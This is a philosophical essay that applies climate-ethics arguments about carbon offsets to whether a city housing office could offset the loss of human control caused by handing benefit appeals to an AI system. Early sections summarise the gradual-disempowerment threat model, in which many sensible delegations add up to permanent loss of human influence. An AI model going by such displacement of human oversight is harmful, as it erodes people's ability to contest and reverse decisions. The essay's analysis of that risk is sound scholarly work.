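# Offsetting the loss of human control caused by one delegation

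## What it means to offset one delegation

Offsetting a harm means making up for it with a separate act that does at least as much good. Carbon offsets are the best-known kind. An air passenger pays for someone else to plant trees or hand out efficient cooking stoves, and the carbon saved is supposed to balance the carbon from the flight. Some firms also offset the forests or wildlife habitat they destroy, and some people who eat meat donate to charities that improve the lives of farmed animals.

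The harm here is a loss of human control, meaning people's ability to decide, contest and reverse what happens in their society. A delegation happens when an organisation hands an AI system a decision or task that people used to handle, and some researchers think this reduces human control a little. If so, perhaps the organisation could give control back somewhere else, much as a passenger pays for trees to offset a flight. Most of the arguments for and against that idea come from climate ethics, and applying them to delegation goes beyond what their writers had in mind.

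### How sensible replacements could add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the worry. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over society through many small replacements of people by AI, with no sudden takeover. The argument begins with why economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests, to the extent that they do. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The paper puts more weight on a second reason, which is that these systems have always needed people to function.

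In the economy, pay for human labour makes up about 60% of US national income and consumer spending about 70%, so firms mostly need people both as workers and customers. If AI does the work, less money reaches households, and firms have less reason to make what households want. In culture, beliefs and stories have needed human minds to spread, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear along with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read would weaken that limit by making the spread of beliefs less dependent on people. The state depends on citizens for taxes and staff, and officials and soldiers can question or refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxpayers and tend to answer to them less. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might behave the same way.

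Losses in one of these areas can cause losses in another. Suppose AI takes over much of the paid work and the government responds by supporting everyone who has lost a wage. This economic remedy leaves citizens with less influence over the government, because they now depend on it for income and it no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues think a process like this could end with humans permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps with human extinction.

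No one has to plan any of this, and each step can look like good management. A firm that delegates makes faster decisions and may take customers from firms that refuse. A public agency that automates saves on salaries and applies its rules more consistently, and the public may notice shorter queues and less petty corruption. Kulveit and colleagues see the danger in the "cumulative effect of many smaller shifts". Whoever decides on a single delegation sees a clear, immediate benefit and only a tiny share of a risk that everyone bears. Pollution has the same structure, which is the main reason for looking to climate ethics.

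*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes several scenarios of this type and points out that they all assume AI will keep improving without interruption. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, accept that individually reasonable delegations can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions, but deny that delegation by itself amounts to disempowerment. People constantly delegate while keeping the power to take the job back, they argue, and permanent disempowerment would require people to lose every realistic means of doing so.

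The claim that one delegation carries some expected loss of human control is therefore an assumption, not a finding. "Expected" means the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability, so a delegation can carry an expected loss even if it turns out to cause no loss. Offsetting requires this assumption because there must be an expected loss to offset.

Climate ethics has been through a similar dispute. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong denied that a single Sunday drive harms anybody. John Broome, another philosopher, replied that in a chaotic atmosphere one person's emissions can make the difference between a tornado and no tornado, and are slightly more likely to cause an extra one than to prevent one. John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, even attach a number to a return flight from London to Bangkok: 0.0009 expected deaths this century,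 or about two weeks of life. (The inputs they list actually multiply out to roughly 0.0014, but the order of magnitude is what matters.)

There is no comparable figure for delegation. Kulveit and colleagues say that work is still needed on measuring disempowerment and on distinguishing AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. Because that distinction is hard to draw, it can be unclear whether a delegation reduces human control or increases it. An office that uses AI to clear a backlog, for example, might leave its clients better able to contest decisions. The assumption that a delegation reduces control is most plausible where it removes the human decision-maker, and weaker where an AI system only prepares documents for a person who decides.

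### How a carbon offset works

The standard definition of an offset in climate policy comes from *AR6 WGIII Annex I*, a glossary by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. In an offset, one party reduces, avoids or removes a unit of greenhouse gas emissions, and another buys that unit to counterbalance a unit of its own emissions.

In *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, Elson (2024) considers his own return flight from London to Montreal, which had a carbon footprint of 2.09 tonnes. A website offered him an offset for £14.61 (about £7 a tonne), of the kind that typically pays for more efficient cookstoves in poorer countries. Offsetting the flight by planting trees in the UK would have cost £59.40. If he stays at home, he emits nothing, which he calls "gross zero". If he flies and buys the offset, his gross emissions are still 2.09 tonnes, but his net emissions are zero because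 the offset saves 2.09 tonnes elsewhere. Elson asks whether net zero is morally as good as gross zero, or nearly as good.

He uses "net zero" more loosely than the IPCC, which defines it as the point when *removals* from the air balance emissions over a specified period. A cookstove makes somebody else emit less than they otherwise would have, but it leaves the carbon from the flight in the air. The difference between restoring what was lost and paying others to cause less loss will matter for human control too.

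The saving from an offset also has to be real. The IPCC's criteria include additionality (the saving would not have happened without the payment), no leakage (the emissions must not reappear somewhere else) and permanence. Carbon markets have a poor record of meeting such criteria. The *Oxford Principles for Net Zero Aligned Carbon Offsetting revised 2024* (2024), guidelines from the University of Oxford's Smith School, notes that analyses of the most common types of project have found over-crediting, and that some organisations and standards bodies have dropped the word "offsetting" to avoid misleading claims.

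John and colleagues use a more general definition for moral purposes. To offset a harmful act is to perform a separate act that does at least as much good as the first did harm, with the intention of making the first act permissible. The definition leaves open whether the second act does make the first permissible. They then sort offsets by whom they help.

Unlike an offset, a pollution tax works by changing how much people pollute, whatever the government spends the revenue on. *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (Heutel and Kelleher, 2024) describes the textbook version, in which the tax on each unit of pollution equals the damage that one more unit does to others. Polluters then cut back wherever doing so costs them less than the tax. An offset works through what the money buys, so it fails if the money buys nothing, even if the price discouraged some buyers from flying.

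Fines also differ from offsets. Heutel and Kelleher use the philosopher Michael Sandel's distinction between a fine, which expresses moral disapproval, and a fee, which is simply a price. Someone who pays a parking fine has still done something they should not have done, whereas someone who buys an offset usually hopes it leaves nothing to disapprove of.

Compensation goes to the person harmed. In an example from John and colleagues, Hiroki drops a brick on Gemma's foot and breaks a bone, then pays her hospital bills and helps her around the house. He owes her that help, but he has still hurt and wronged her. If he had instead sent the money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, Gemma would have got nothing. John and colleagues count either response as offsetting if Hiroki intends it to make his act right, but in everyday speech only the help to Gemma would be called compensation.

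### The housing office

Suppose a city housing office hears 10,000 benefit appeals a year. An officer reads each file, listens to the claimant and writes a decision. The office proposes to hand all 10,000 appeals to an AI system and to make up for the resulting loss of human control. Suppose also that the system makes no more mistakes than the officers did, since a loss of accuracy would be a separate reason to object to the plan.

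The city is imaginary, but its plan is plausible. Nevada's employment agency has prepared a Google-run tool for appeals over unemployment benefits, as The Nevada Independent reported in *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The tool reviews the evidence from the hearing, checks the law and drafts a ruling in about five minutes, compared with ten minutes to several hours without it. Claimants do not have to consent. A human referee must sign off on each ruling, which adds 10 to 30 minutes, so the simplest appeals may not get any faster. Nevada has therefore kept a person in the process, at least formally, whereas the imaginary city removes the officer from the decision.

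Five acts might serve as the city's offset:

- Keep a human appeal on request in the same office, so that any claimant unhappy with the AI system's decision can have an officer decide the case afresh.
- Pay the affected claimants.
- Fund human reviewers in another city.
- Pay another city not to automate its own appeals.
- Give to a malaria charity, on the ground that the lives saved matter more than the control lost.

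The human appeal is arguably closer to a better-designed delegation than to an offset, because it reduces the loss of control from the delegation itself. The malaria donation may do more good than everything else on the list, but it doesn't restore human control anywhere.

To compare the five, it helps to divide the loss caused by the delegation into two parts. The *local loss* falls on identifiable people, in this case the claimants who can no longer reach a human decision-maker. The city could list them from its files. In *How AI could rewrite homelessness law*, the housing solicitor Bains describes what this loss might involve in a neighbouring field, the reviews that English local authorities must carry out when a homeless applicant challenges a decision. The law requires an officer to reconsider the case actively and independently. If AI takes over the substance of that judgment, applicants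 may lose the fresh look at their case and be unable to see how the authority reached its conclusion. Without a duty of disclosure, they may not even learn that an AI system was involved.

The *pooled loss* is whatever the delegation adds to a risk that everyone shares, such as permanent disempowerment. The city now has fewer officials who could refuse to apply an unjust rule. It depends a little less on human judgment, and the next city that considers automating can cite it as an example. People who will never claim a benefit share this loss, while claimants bear both parts.

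Neither Kulveit and colleagues nor the writers on carbon offsets draw this division, which is added here for the case of delegation. It doesn't cover every loss. The city's voters, for instance, may lose some oversight of their own housing office, which is neither a claimant's private loss nor a risk to humanity. But the division shows where the comparison with carbon could fail. Nobody can find out whom the emissions from Elson's flight will hurt, and Elson relies on that ignorance when he defends offsets. Nobody can find out whom the pooled loss will hurt either, but the people hurt by the local loss can be identified. A completely successful defence of carbon offsets might therefore still leave the claimants with a grievance.

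### Harm, wrong and later behaviour

"Does the offset work?" can mean several things, and the answers need not agree.

Offsetting a delegation can mean cancelling the harm it does. The housing office's offset does this if people end up with at least as much control as they would have had if the officers had kept the appeals. Whether they do depends on facts, such as whether the other city would have hired its reviewers anyway, and on how one weighs a reviewer there against an officer at the housing office.

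Offsetting a delegation can also mean cancelling the wrong it does. John and colleagues describe an arsonist, Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then donates enough to fire safety abroad to prevent at least as many deaths. Hardly anyone would say that Marvin acted permissibly, even though the donation makes up for the number of deaths. Automating an appeal is far less serious than arson, but a claimant who no longer gets a hearing could make the same kind of complaint as Marvin's victims, and a well-staffed appeals office in another city would not obviously answer it.

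Finally, it can mean asking how the offset affects later behaviour. A city that has offset one delegation may find the next one easier to approve, either because the offset turned out to require little or because having done a good deed seems to justify it, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Habit could have the same result without any offset. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator who opposes relying on the appeals tool, told The Nevada Independent, "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." An offset might restore all the control lost through one delegation and wrong nobody, yet still leave the city with less human control in ten years if it made the next five delegations easier to approve.

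## Four kinds of offset and who each one helps

Whether an offset can cancel a wrong depends partly on whom it helps. John and colleagues sort offsets into four kinds on that basis, and they illustrate all four with Hiroki, Gemma and the brick:

- Prevention: Hiroki lets go of the brick above Gemma's foot but catches it before it lands, so she comes to no harm.
- Compensation: the brick lands, and Hiroki helps Gemma afterwards.
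- On-target offsetting: Hiroki gives instead to the charity for bricklayers' feet, so other people avoid an injury like Gemma's.
- Off-target offsetting: Hiroki gives instead to UNICEF, so other people get a benefit that has nothing to do with feet.

Prevention and compensation can overlap. If Gemma heals faster because Hiroki pays for her treatment, his money prevents some of the harm as well as making up for it.

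These distinctions matter a great deal in non-consequentialist theories, on which an act can be wrong even if it produces the best overall result. If Hiroki catches the brick, the drop and the catch taken together may be unobjectionable. Compensation does not undo the original wrong, although refusing to compensate might be a further wrong. Giving to anybody else normally does not fulfil the duty to Gemma. John and colleagues mention one exception, from the philosopher Victor Tadros. If two people have each wronged somebody, and each can help the other's victim more efficiently, they may have to swap duties.

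It is harder to explain why on-target gifts should count for more than off-target ones. John and colleagues know of no off-target act that people commonly call offsetting, so most people seem to see some point in repairing the kind of damage they cause. But once Gemma is left out, it isn't obvious why a stranger's broken foot should concern Hiroki more than a stranger's malaria. They favour the explanation that people who cause a harm ought to signal that it is bad, which may discourage others from causing it and help people organise against it. On that reasoning, a city that replaces its own officers and funds human reviewers elsewhere at least signals that human review matters, which it would not do by donating to fight malaria.

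### Why the flight looked different from the fire

Marvin, the arsonist who donates to fire safety abroad, is an on-target offsetter because he saves other people from the kind of death he caused. John and colleagues compare him with Nikita, who flies from London to Thailand for a holiday and pays a charity to plant trees that will absorb at least as much greenhouse gas. Many people who condemn Marvin would say that Nikita's donation makes her flight acceptable. Yet both do harm, both produce a benefit of similar kind and size, and both hope that the benefit will make the harmful act permissible. Anyone who excuses Nikita but condemns Marvin needs to identify a relevant difference between them.

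Marvin's crime is far worse, though John and colleagues also argue that no level of seriousness marks a principled boundary between wrongs that people can and can't offset. Defenders of carbon offsets had instead relied on the claim that Nikita, unlike Marvin, prevents the harm.

In the lecture *The Public and Private Morality of Climate Change*, Broome (2012) called offsetting "a way to avoid harming in the first place". Warming depends on how much greenhouse gas the air contains, not which molecules are there. Someone who removes a tonne for every tonne they emit therefore adds nothing on balance, and Broome concluded that such a person does no harm through climate change.

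It mattered to Broome that offsetting prevents harm rather than compensating for it. He regards the duty not to harm as a duty of justice, which people owe to each person they might harm. He put the bill for compensation at only a couple of hundred dollars a year for someone in a rich country, using the economist William Nordhaus's estimate of $7.40 a tonne. But he thought compensation would fail, because no emitter could reach every victim across the world and far into the future, or know how much to pay. Offsets would fail for the same reasons if they were only a kind of compensation.

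Other philosophers made the same claim. William MacAskill wrote in *Doing Good Better* (2015), in a passage that John and colleagues quote, that offsetting "prevents anyone from ever being harmed by your emissions". Lawford-Smith, in *Offsetting Class Privilege* (2016), wrote that people who offset their emissions "neutralize the harms they might otherwise do". Her paper mainly argues that people who benefit from class privilege, even blamelessly, should take on burdens to undermine its sources, for instance by pressing employers to remove names from CVs. This case is closer to delegation than carbon emissions are, because the harm comes from a social system to which many people contribute. It also shows how broadly the word "offset" can be used, since anonymous CVs might weaken class privilege in future but would come too late to prevent the disadvantage that people have already suffered.

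The philosopher Foerster defended the prevention view in Vacchablogga's blog post *Carbon offsetting ≠ moral offsetting* (2019) by comparing a flight to driving a car with bad brakes. The drive would be wrong because it would probably hurt someone. Repairing the brakes first makes it permissible by preventing the harm, so there is no harm to weigh against the good of the repair. Foerster thinks a carbon offset does the same for a flight, and so doesn't count as a *moral* offset. A meat-eater's donation to an animal charity does count, because it helps other animals and does nothing for the ones eaten.

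This rests on a condition from Foerster's earlier work, that an act offsets a harm only if the harm is still a harm when one does both. A parent who leaves a child at soccer practice and returns an hour later has not offset anything, because leaving a child who will be collected is harmless. *The Morality of Carbon Offsets for Luxury Emissions* (Broadhead and Placani, 2021) adopts the condition and treats carbon offsetting as moral offsetting, but then defends it on the ground that it nullifies the harm. These claims are inconsistent, because if the harm is gone, carbon offsetting fails Foerster's condition for the same reason the soccer case does.

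The brakes comparison also assumes that planting trees protects the same people Nikita's flight would have hurt, just as repairing a car's brakes protects the pedestrians that car would have hit. Whether planting trees does this depends on how the atmosphere works.

### Who gets hit by which storm

Suppose climate harm depended only on the total mass of greenhouse gas in the air at some later date. Then adding a tonne and removing a tonne by that date would leave the harm unchanged, and the early defenders would be right.

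Weather is different because the atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its state grow into large ones. John and colleagues quote the meteorologist Edward Lorenz, who estimated that small errors in the broad structure of the weather double in about three days, and that errors in details such as the position of a single cloud double within hours. Even at the slower rate, a difference would double twenty times in two months, becoming about a million times larger if nothing limited its growth. Moving several kilograms of carbon dioxide from one place to another is apparently enough to start this process, though a butterfly's wingbeat is too weak.

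A flight over the Atlantic in May sets off one series of changes in the weather, and planting trees in the Congo Basin in June sets off another, which does not reverse the first. Decades later, storms and droughts happen at different times and places than if Nikita had stayed at home, so they harm some people who would have been safe and spare others who would have suffered. It would take an extraordinary coincidence for the trees to protect the same people the flight harms. John and colleagues conclude that ordinary carbon offsetting is on-target offsetting, like Marvin's donation.

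Stefánsson's *Should I offset or should I do more good?* sets out the argument more exactly. The flight might cause one storm, and the offset might prevent another. The offset cannot stop the first storm, and the second would have hit different people. If each person has a right not to be harmed, protecting the second group does not give the first group what the passenger owed them.

The claim that the offset has no chance of stopping the first storm is most plausible for storms that come soon after the flight, before the trees have absorbed much carbon. Stefánsson argues that buying the offset early would not solve the problem. He imagines a baby who offsets a lifetime of emissions in advance and goes for a drive twenty years later. The drive can still cause a storm that would not otherwise have happened, even though the air contains less carbon than it would have without the offset.

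He allows an exception. Suppose a driver about to set off on a Sunday drive sees a neighbour about to drive the same route in a similar car at the same speed. If the driver pays the neighbour to stay at home, the payment may prevent the same harm that the driver's own trip would have caused. Real offsets are rarely like this, since a cookstove in another country is far from the flight in both place and time.

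Elson invents an example with three people. His passenger can stay at home, fly and spend £14.61 on an overpriced drink, or fly and spend it on an offset.

| | Jessica, 2027 | Sumaiya, 2057 | Alex, 2087 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | safe | tornado | safe |
| Fly without an offset | tornado | safe | tornado |
| Fly with an offset | tornado | safe | safe |

There is one tornado if the passenger stays at home and one if the passenger flies with an offset, so the offset brings the flight to net zero tornadoes. But the offset saves Alex and does nothing for Jessica, who would have been safe if the passenger had stayed at home. Sumaiya is better off because of the flight itself, with or without the offset. In a fuller version of the example, the offset also disturbs the early weather, so that the first tornado hits a man called Will in 2030 instead of Jessica in 2027. Elson removes this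 complication by supposing that the money sits in a bank for a decade before anybody plants a tree.

Nobody could fill in this table for a real flight, but John and colleagues argue that a passenger can still harm Jessica by such a long and unpredictable route. They imagine a machine with countless parts and a single button. Pressing the button starts a process too complicated for anyone to follow, which ends with the death of a randomly selected person in a nearby town. Whoever presses it has surely harmed that person. And if unpredictability ruled out harm, no emission would harm anybody, and Nikita would have had nothing to offset.

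Elson thinks this leaves defenders of offsets with a dilemma. If all that matters is the total amount of carbon in the air, offsets look effective, but it's hard to explain why one flight was wrong when it makes no difference to anyone. If the flight was wrong because it might cause a tornado, the offset was needed but does not undo that tornado. To avoid the dilemma, Elson judges the passenger by the risk to each person instead of by whom the tornado actually hits.

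### How Broome's own argument undermined his earlier one

The premise about chaos comes partly from *Against Denialism* (Broome 2019), where Broome argued that a single Sunday drive will lead to different typhoons and different outbreaks of cholera decades later. He wanted to show that individual emissions matter, but his argument also means that removing an equal amount of carbon elsewhere can't be relied on to spare the people the drive would harm.

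Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, points out the conflict and concludes that, on Broome's later view, an offset could work only by instantly removing the same molecules that the driver emitted, which is impossible. This conclusion is too strong, because Broome measures expected harm by the amount of carbon dioxide emitted, so removing an equal amount should reduce the expected total whichever molecules it takes. Bakshi also accepts in a footnote that offsetting might lower the expected harm of a person's life overall. The argument from chaos defeats the narrower claim that people who offset all their emissions harm nobody.

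Broome seems to agree. Elson reports, from personal communication, that Broome has given up his 2012 view for one closer to Elson's. Stefánsson thanks Broome for suggesting a better formulation of the argument against that earlier view. In his 2023 essay *The focus on emissions*, Broome writes that cancelling a trip might prevent a hurricane a hundred years later or divert one onto a more destructive path. He still says that people who want to avoid harming others could bring their emissions to zero by offsetting. The two statements are compatible if avoiding harm means not adding to anyone's risk, but not if it means that nobody ends up worse off.

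### The housing office's five acts

None of these writers discusses delegation, so applying their categories to the housing office extends their work. The same act can fall into different categories depending on which loss it is meant to offset.

| Act | Local loss to the claimants | Pooled loss to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Human appeal in the same office | Prevents part of it | Prevents part of it |
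| Payments to the claimants | Compensates them | Leaves it in place |
| Human reviewers in another city | Gives other people a similar benefit | May restore some control elsewhere |
| Payment to another city not to automate | Gives other people a similar benefit | May avoid a further loss |
| Malaria donation | Gives other people a different benefit | Leaves it in place |

The human appeal resembles a filter on a factory's smokestack, which John and colleagues give as an example of a carbon offset that actually prevents harm. The filter captures carbon before it reaches the air, so the carbon never affects the weather. Likewise, a claimant who can still take the case to an officer never loses access to a human decision-maker.

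Prevention in their sense leaves no harm at all, and the appeal would leave some. Suppose that 2,000 of the 10,000 claimants ask for an officer. They get a human decision, though later than before. Among the other 8,000, someone who knows about the appeal and is happy with the AI system's answer has kept the ability to contest it, but someone who never understood the letter, or was too ill to start again, has lost it in practice. The appeal also prevents very little if the officer approves whatever the system decided instead of giving the case the fresh and independent look that Bains describes in homelessness law. And the office would still employ fewer people who could refuse to apply an unjust rule, so the appeal prevents only part of the pooled loss.

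Paying the claimants at least helps the people who lost something. Broome rejected compensation for emissions partly because the victims were too many and too scattered to reach, but the city can reach its claimants because it has their addresses. It would still struggle to set the amount, Broome's other difficulty, because nobody knows what a lost hearing is worth. The claimants would also still have no officer, just as Hiroki's money doesn't heal Gemma's broken foot.

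Reviewers in another city help that city's claimants and none of the 10,000. The two cities could confirm this by comparing their lists of names, without any theory of chaos. Paying another city not to automate also fails to help the 10,000. In a closely similar example from Elson, if Teresa pulls his cat's tail, she cannot make up for it by paying a friend not to pull the tail of the friend's own cat. Tadros's exception suggests a better arrangement. If both cities had automated their appeals, and each could more easily provide officers for the other's claimants, swapping officers would give claimants in both cities a human hearing.

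Carbon offsets have a similar gap when a flight does more than one kind of harm. Broadhead and Placani imagine a flight from Buenos Aires to Caracas that contributes to asthma among the people living under its path. A carbon offset does nothing about the asthma, and they accept that an activity may be impermissible for such reasons even if the offset deals with its effect on the climate. The claimants are like the people under the flight path.

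The objection from chaotic weather may be weaker for the pooled loss than it is for carbon. A tornado can hit Jessica and miss Alex, but permanent disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would affect humanity as a whole. If the delegation made that outcome slightly more likely and the reviewers in the other city made it slightly less likely, the second change would protect largely the same people the first put at risk. Stefánsson's argument depends on their being different people. The housing office would then be more like the driver who pays a neighbour to stay at home, and its reviewers elsewhere might prevent the pooled loss while doing nothing about the local one.

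This depends on how disempowerment would happen. If it came in 2050 instead of 2080, it would affect different people, much as Elson's tornadoes do. Some countries could also lose control of their institutions long before others. A city that removed officers at home and paid for reviewers abroad might then move the danger from one population to another.

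## Whether leaving everyone's risk unchanged removes the wrong

A carbon offset for a flight almost never protects the people the flight harms. But perhaps the passenger's duty is only to avoid exposing anyone to extra risk. The philosophers Barry and Cullity defend some carbon offsets on that basis in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*

They argue that an act imposes risk on someone only if it worsens that person's *prospect*, meaning the outcomes the person might face and the probability of each, given the evidence available at the time of the act. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if an all-knowing ballistics expert could have predicted that the bullet would miss everyone, because the shooter did not have that prediction.

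Suppose one of a hundred people must suffer a harm, and a lottery will decide who. Each person has a numbered ball in a bag, and someone shakes the bag just before the draw. The shake has a 99% chance of changing who suffers, but each person's chance of suffering is one in a hundred both before and after it, so nobody's prospects are worse. On Barry and Cullity's view, the person who shook the bag imposed no risk on anyone.

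In the main example, people in an upstream town go boating on a river, and their engines discharge a toxin that can poison people downstream. Peg rows, so she adds no toxin. Meg takes a motor boat but also runs a machine that removes as much toxin from the river as her engine releases, so the expected level downstream is the same as if she had stayed at home. Meg adds toxin in one place and removes it in another, and Peg's oars stir the toxin already in the water, so either of them may change who falls ill, but neither makes anyone more likely to fall ill.

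Greg goes boating on the same river as Meg but runs his extractor in a different river, which has a different town downstream. The two rivers together contain no more toxin than if he had stayed at home. But people in the first town are now more likely to fall ill and people in the second less likely, and it is hard to see how the lower risk to the second town could justify the higher risk to the first. So an offset has to protect the people whose risk went up, even if it doesn't protect the particular people who end up ill.

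Barry and Cullity think that someone who emits carbon and removes an equal amount is like Meg, because everyone lives under the same atmosphere. John and colleagues reject carbon offsetting, but they agree that an extra kilogram of carbon dioxide raises everybody's chance of disaster and that removing a kilogram lowers it again. The defence works only if the passenger buys enough offsets at the right times. Even then, Barry and Cullity claim only that the passenger is neither reckless nor negligent, which leaves room for other moral objections.

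### Paying Ned to stay at home

Meg's extractor is a *restoring offset* because it takes toxin out of the river. A *forestalling offset* consists of paying someone else not to do the same harm. Barry and Cullity reject forestalling offsets. Berkey's *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* sets out their reasons and partly disputes them.

Suppose one boat trip releases enough toxin to cause one expected cancer death in a town downstream. Ned is about to go boating, but his neighbour pays him to cancel and goes instead. The town faces the same risk as if the neighbour had done nothing, yet Barry and Cullity think the neighbour acts wrongly. They argue that when one person's act stops another from imposing a risk, we should compare the result with a world in which neither imposes one. In that world Ned and his neighbour both stay ashore, so the neighbour's trip adds one expected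 death.

They take a similar view of help that someone already owes. Suppose the town hires a man to extract 100 units of toxin from the river, and he does so but then goes boating for fun, which pollutes it again. The river is no dirtier than before the town hired him. But he owed the town a cleaner river, so the fair comparison is with the river as it would be if he had cleaned it and not gone boating.

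These rules would exclude many of the offsets that people buy. Cookstove schemes prevent other people's emissions, so Barry and Cullity's argument does not support them. Their argument could support planting trees, if the trees absorb the carbon soon enough.

Berkey agrees that something is wrong with buying off Ned but thinks Barry and Cullity's rule is too strict. He imagines that the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin. The boater can extract toxin for $1 a unit, pay Ned $50 to cancel his trip, or do some of each.

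| | Boater adds | Ned adds | Extractor removes | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract 100 units for $100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Pay Ned $50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,100 |
| Pay Ned $50 and extract 50 units for $50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 1,050 |

Barry and Cullity's rule permits extraction alone but forbids the combination, because it compares the final 1,050 units with the 1,000 that the river would contain if nobody went boating. Berkey finds this implausible because the combination costs the boater the same $100 and leaves the town safer.

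Berkey argues that a boater who pays Ned takes advantage of Ned's wrongful plan to justify the trip more cheaply. The boater must therefore spend at least what extracting all 100 units would cost, and should spend it on whatever combination reduces the risk most. If no extractor exists, paying Ned cannot make the trip permissible. Berkey applies similar reasoning to carbon offsets, which are cheap partly because so few people buy them. If it is wrong not to offset luxury emissions, today's buyers are profiting from other people's wrongdoing, and they ought to spend what removing the carbon would cost if everyone offset.

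### Somebody, or somebody in particular

Stefánsson thinks that even people who buy restoring offsets are often more like Greg than Meg. He accepts that someone who offsets all their emissions does not increase the total expected harm to the present and future people whom the climate might hurt. But duties of justice are owed to particular people, not to the population as a whole. He argues that emitting and offsetting makes it more likely that some people will suffer harms they would otherwise have escaped, and that others will escape harms they would otherwise have suffered.

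Barry and Cullity reply that this runs together two claims:

- It is now likelier that somebody or other will suffer a harm they would otherwise have escaped.
- There is somebody whose own prospect is now worse.

Shaking the lottery bag makes it more likely that someone will suffer a harm they would otherwise have escaped, but it doesn't raise any individual's chance of being harmed. Greg's boating, by contrast, worsens the prospects of everyone in the first town. Barry and Cullity think a well-timed carbon offset is like the shake, because nobody can name in advance a person, place or date for which the danger has increased.

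If merely changing who suffers were unjust, pressing the button at a pedestrian crossing would be unjust, because it alters the timing of many drivers' journeys and so, eventually, who has an accident. Stefánsson discusses a similar example, going for a walk, and answers that we should be more confident that emitting and offsetting harms someone than that going for a walk does. But Barry and Cullity point out that confidence cannot be what matters, because anyone who shakes the bag can be 99% confident of changing who suffers. They leave open whether shaking it is objectionable in some other way, but argue that having one's prospect worsened is a separate and more serious complaint, which nobody can make against Meg.

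This seems right about risk, and Stefánsson partly concedes it. He allows that offsetting everything might leave nobody facing extra risk at the outset, apart from differences in timing. His remaining objection is that people have a right not to suffer harm, in addition to any right not to face extra risk. If so, a person harmed by the flight can still complain, whatever their risk was beforehand.

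*Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) considers an offset that prevents only some of the risks that a person's emissions impose on others. Such an offset may fulfil some of that person's duties to particular people, even if not all of them.

### Two bags and a game of musical chairs

Stefánsson and Willners have also argued that the lottery bag is the wrong model. Their alternative, which Elson quotes, has two bags with identical sets of balls. Most balls represent people somewhere in the world, and the rest are blank. Anyone whose ball comes out of the first bag suffers a harm, and anyone whose ball comes out of the second receives a benefit. Drawing from both leaves the expected total harm unchanged, but the two draws will almost never pick the same person. Stefánsson and Willners conclude that there is a strong moral reason not to draw.

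An important difference between the examples is that somebody was going to suffer in the lottery whatever happened, whereas in the new example the harm bag can stay closed. Barry and Cullity reply in *Another Shake of the Bag* that their original distinction still holds. Showing that an act may change who suffers, they argue, does not show that it worsens anyone's prospect.

Elson accepts the two bags as a model of offsetting and sees nothing unjust in drawing from both. He asks whether everybody could reasonably accept the draws, and he thinks they could, since everyone has a ball in each bag and nobody knows whose will come out. He compares their position to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. If Jessica knew that her ball would come out of the harm bag, she could not reasonably accept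 the draws without a very good reason.

Elson also denies that there is any natural distribution of climate harm for an offset to disturb. In his example, an air-conditioning unit is about to explode above one of his students while the class is playing musical chairs. Stopping the music now would injure a different student than stopping it in thirty seconds, but Elson doesn't know which student either choice would injure, and he thinks neither would wrong anyone. It would be different if he knew which seat was dangerous and asked a particular student to sit there. He argues that the weather is like the game because everyone constantly reshuffles it by driving, walking and even breathing.

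Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, doubts that not knowing who the victims are is much of a defence, since it means nobody can compensate them, which looks like a further injustice. He also thinks that not emitting is a natural default, just as someone undecided about a lottery ticket can treat not buying it as the default, even after a lifetime of spending money on other things. Many moral theories also treat causing harm as worse than allowing it, which favours the person who does not emit.

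In a rejoinder with the same title, *Carbon Offsets and Concerns about Shifting Harms* (2024), Elson separates the level of emissions from their distribution. An offset can return a passenger to the emissions level of someone who stayed at home, but no choice restores a privileged distribution, because even spending the day in bed affects which people storms hit. He compares this to having to keep savings in one of two investment accounts, when the money will affect somebody in either one.

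Elson argued that if shifting harm is unjust, replacing a car with a bicycle must be unjust too, since making the bicycle also causes emissions. Mintz-Woo avoids this conclusion by allowing people to shift harm when doing so reduces the total. Replacing a car with a bicycle reduces the total, whereas taking a flight and offsetting it at best leaves the total unchanged. Mintz-Woo presents this objection to offset flights as closer to a tie-breaker than a decisive objection, so a good reason for travelling, such as visiting family, might outweigh it.

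### The mercenary's vest

John and colleagues raise a more basic problem. They accept that carbon offsetting can leave everyone's prospect unchanged, but deny that this makes it right. In their example, a repressive government sends a mercenary, Carolina, to kill civilians. She fires several rounds almost straight up, aimed to land on a crowd about thirty seconds later. She then regrets this and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. She cannot tell who will pick it up, but on her evidence it reduces each person's chance of dying by as much as her bullets increased it. Nobody's prospect is worse than before she fired, yet she has clearly acted wrongly. John and colleagues think she would still have acted wrongly if the crowd had contained ten billion people and the bullets had taken a path as complicated as the one from a flight's emissions to a storm.

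Hill's *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting* offers a case without Carolina's intention to kill, which might otherwise explain why she acts wrongly. In it, someone recklessly fires a gun beside a crowd, just to see how it works. The gun also has a switch that dissolves other people's bullets in mid-air, saving one person for every person the shooter kills. Those bullets are already flying, so the switch, like Meg's extractor, forestalls nobody.

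Hill concludes that Meg's kind of boating is wrong too, at least if each trip carries one expected cancer death, because the boater takes that risk for a trivial pleasure that is easy to get in other ways. And if running the extractor takes no sacrifice, the boater ought to run it anyway. Barry and Cullity's own rule gives no credit for help that someone already owes, so running it would not count as offsetting the risk.

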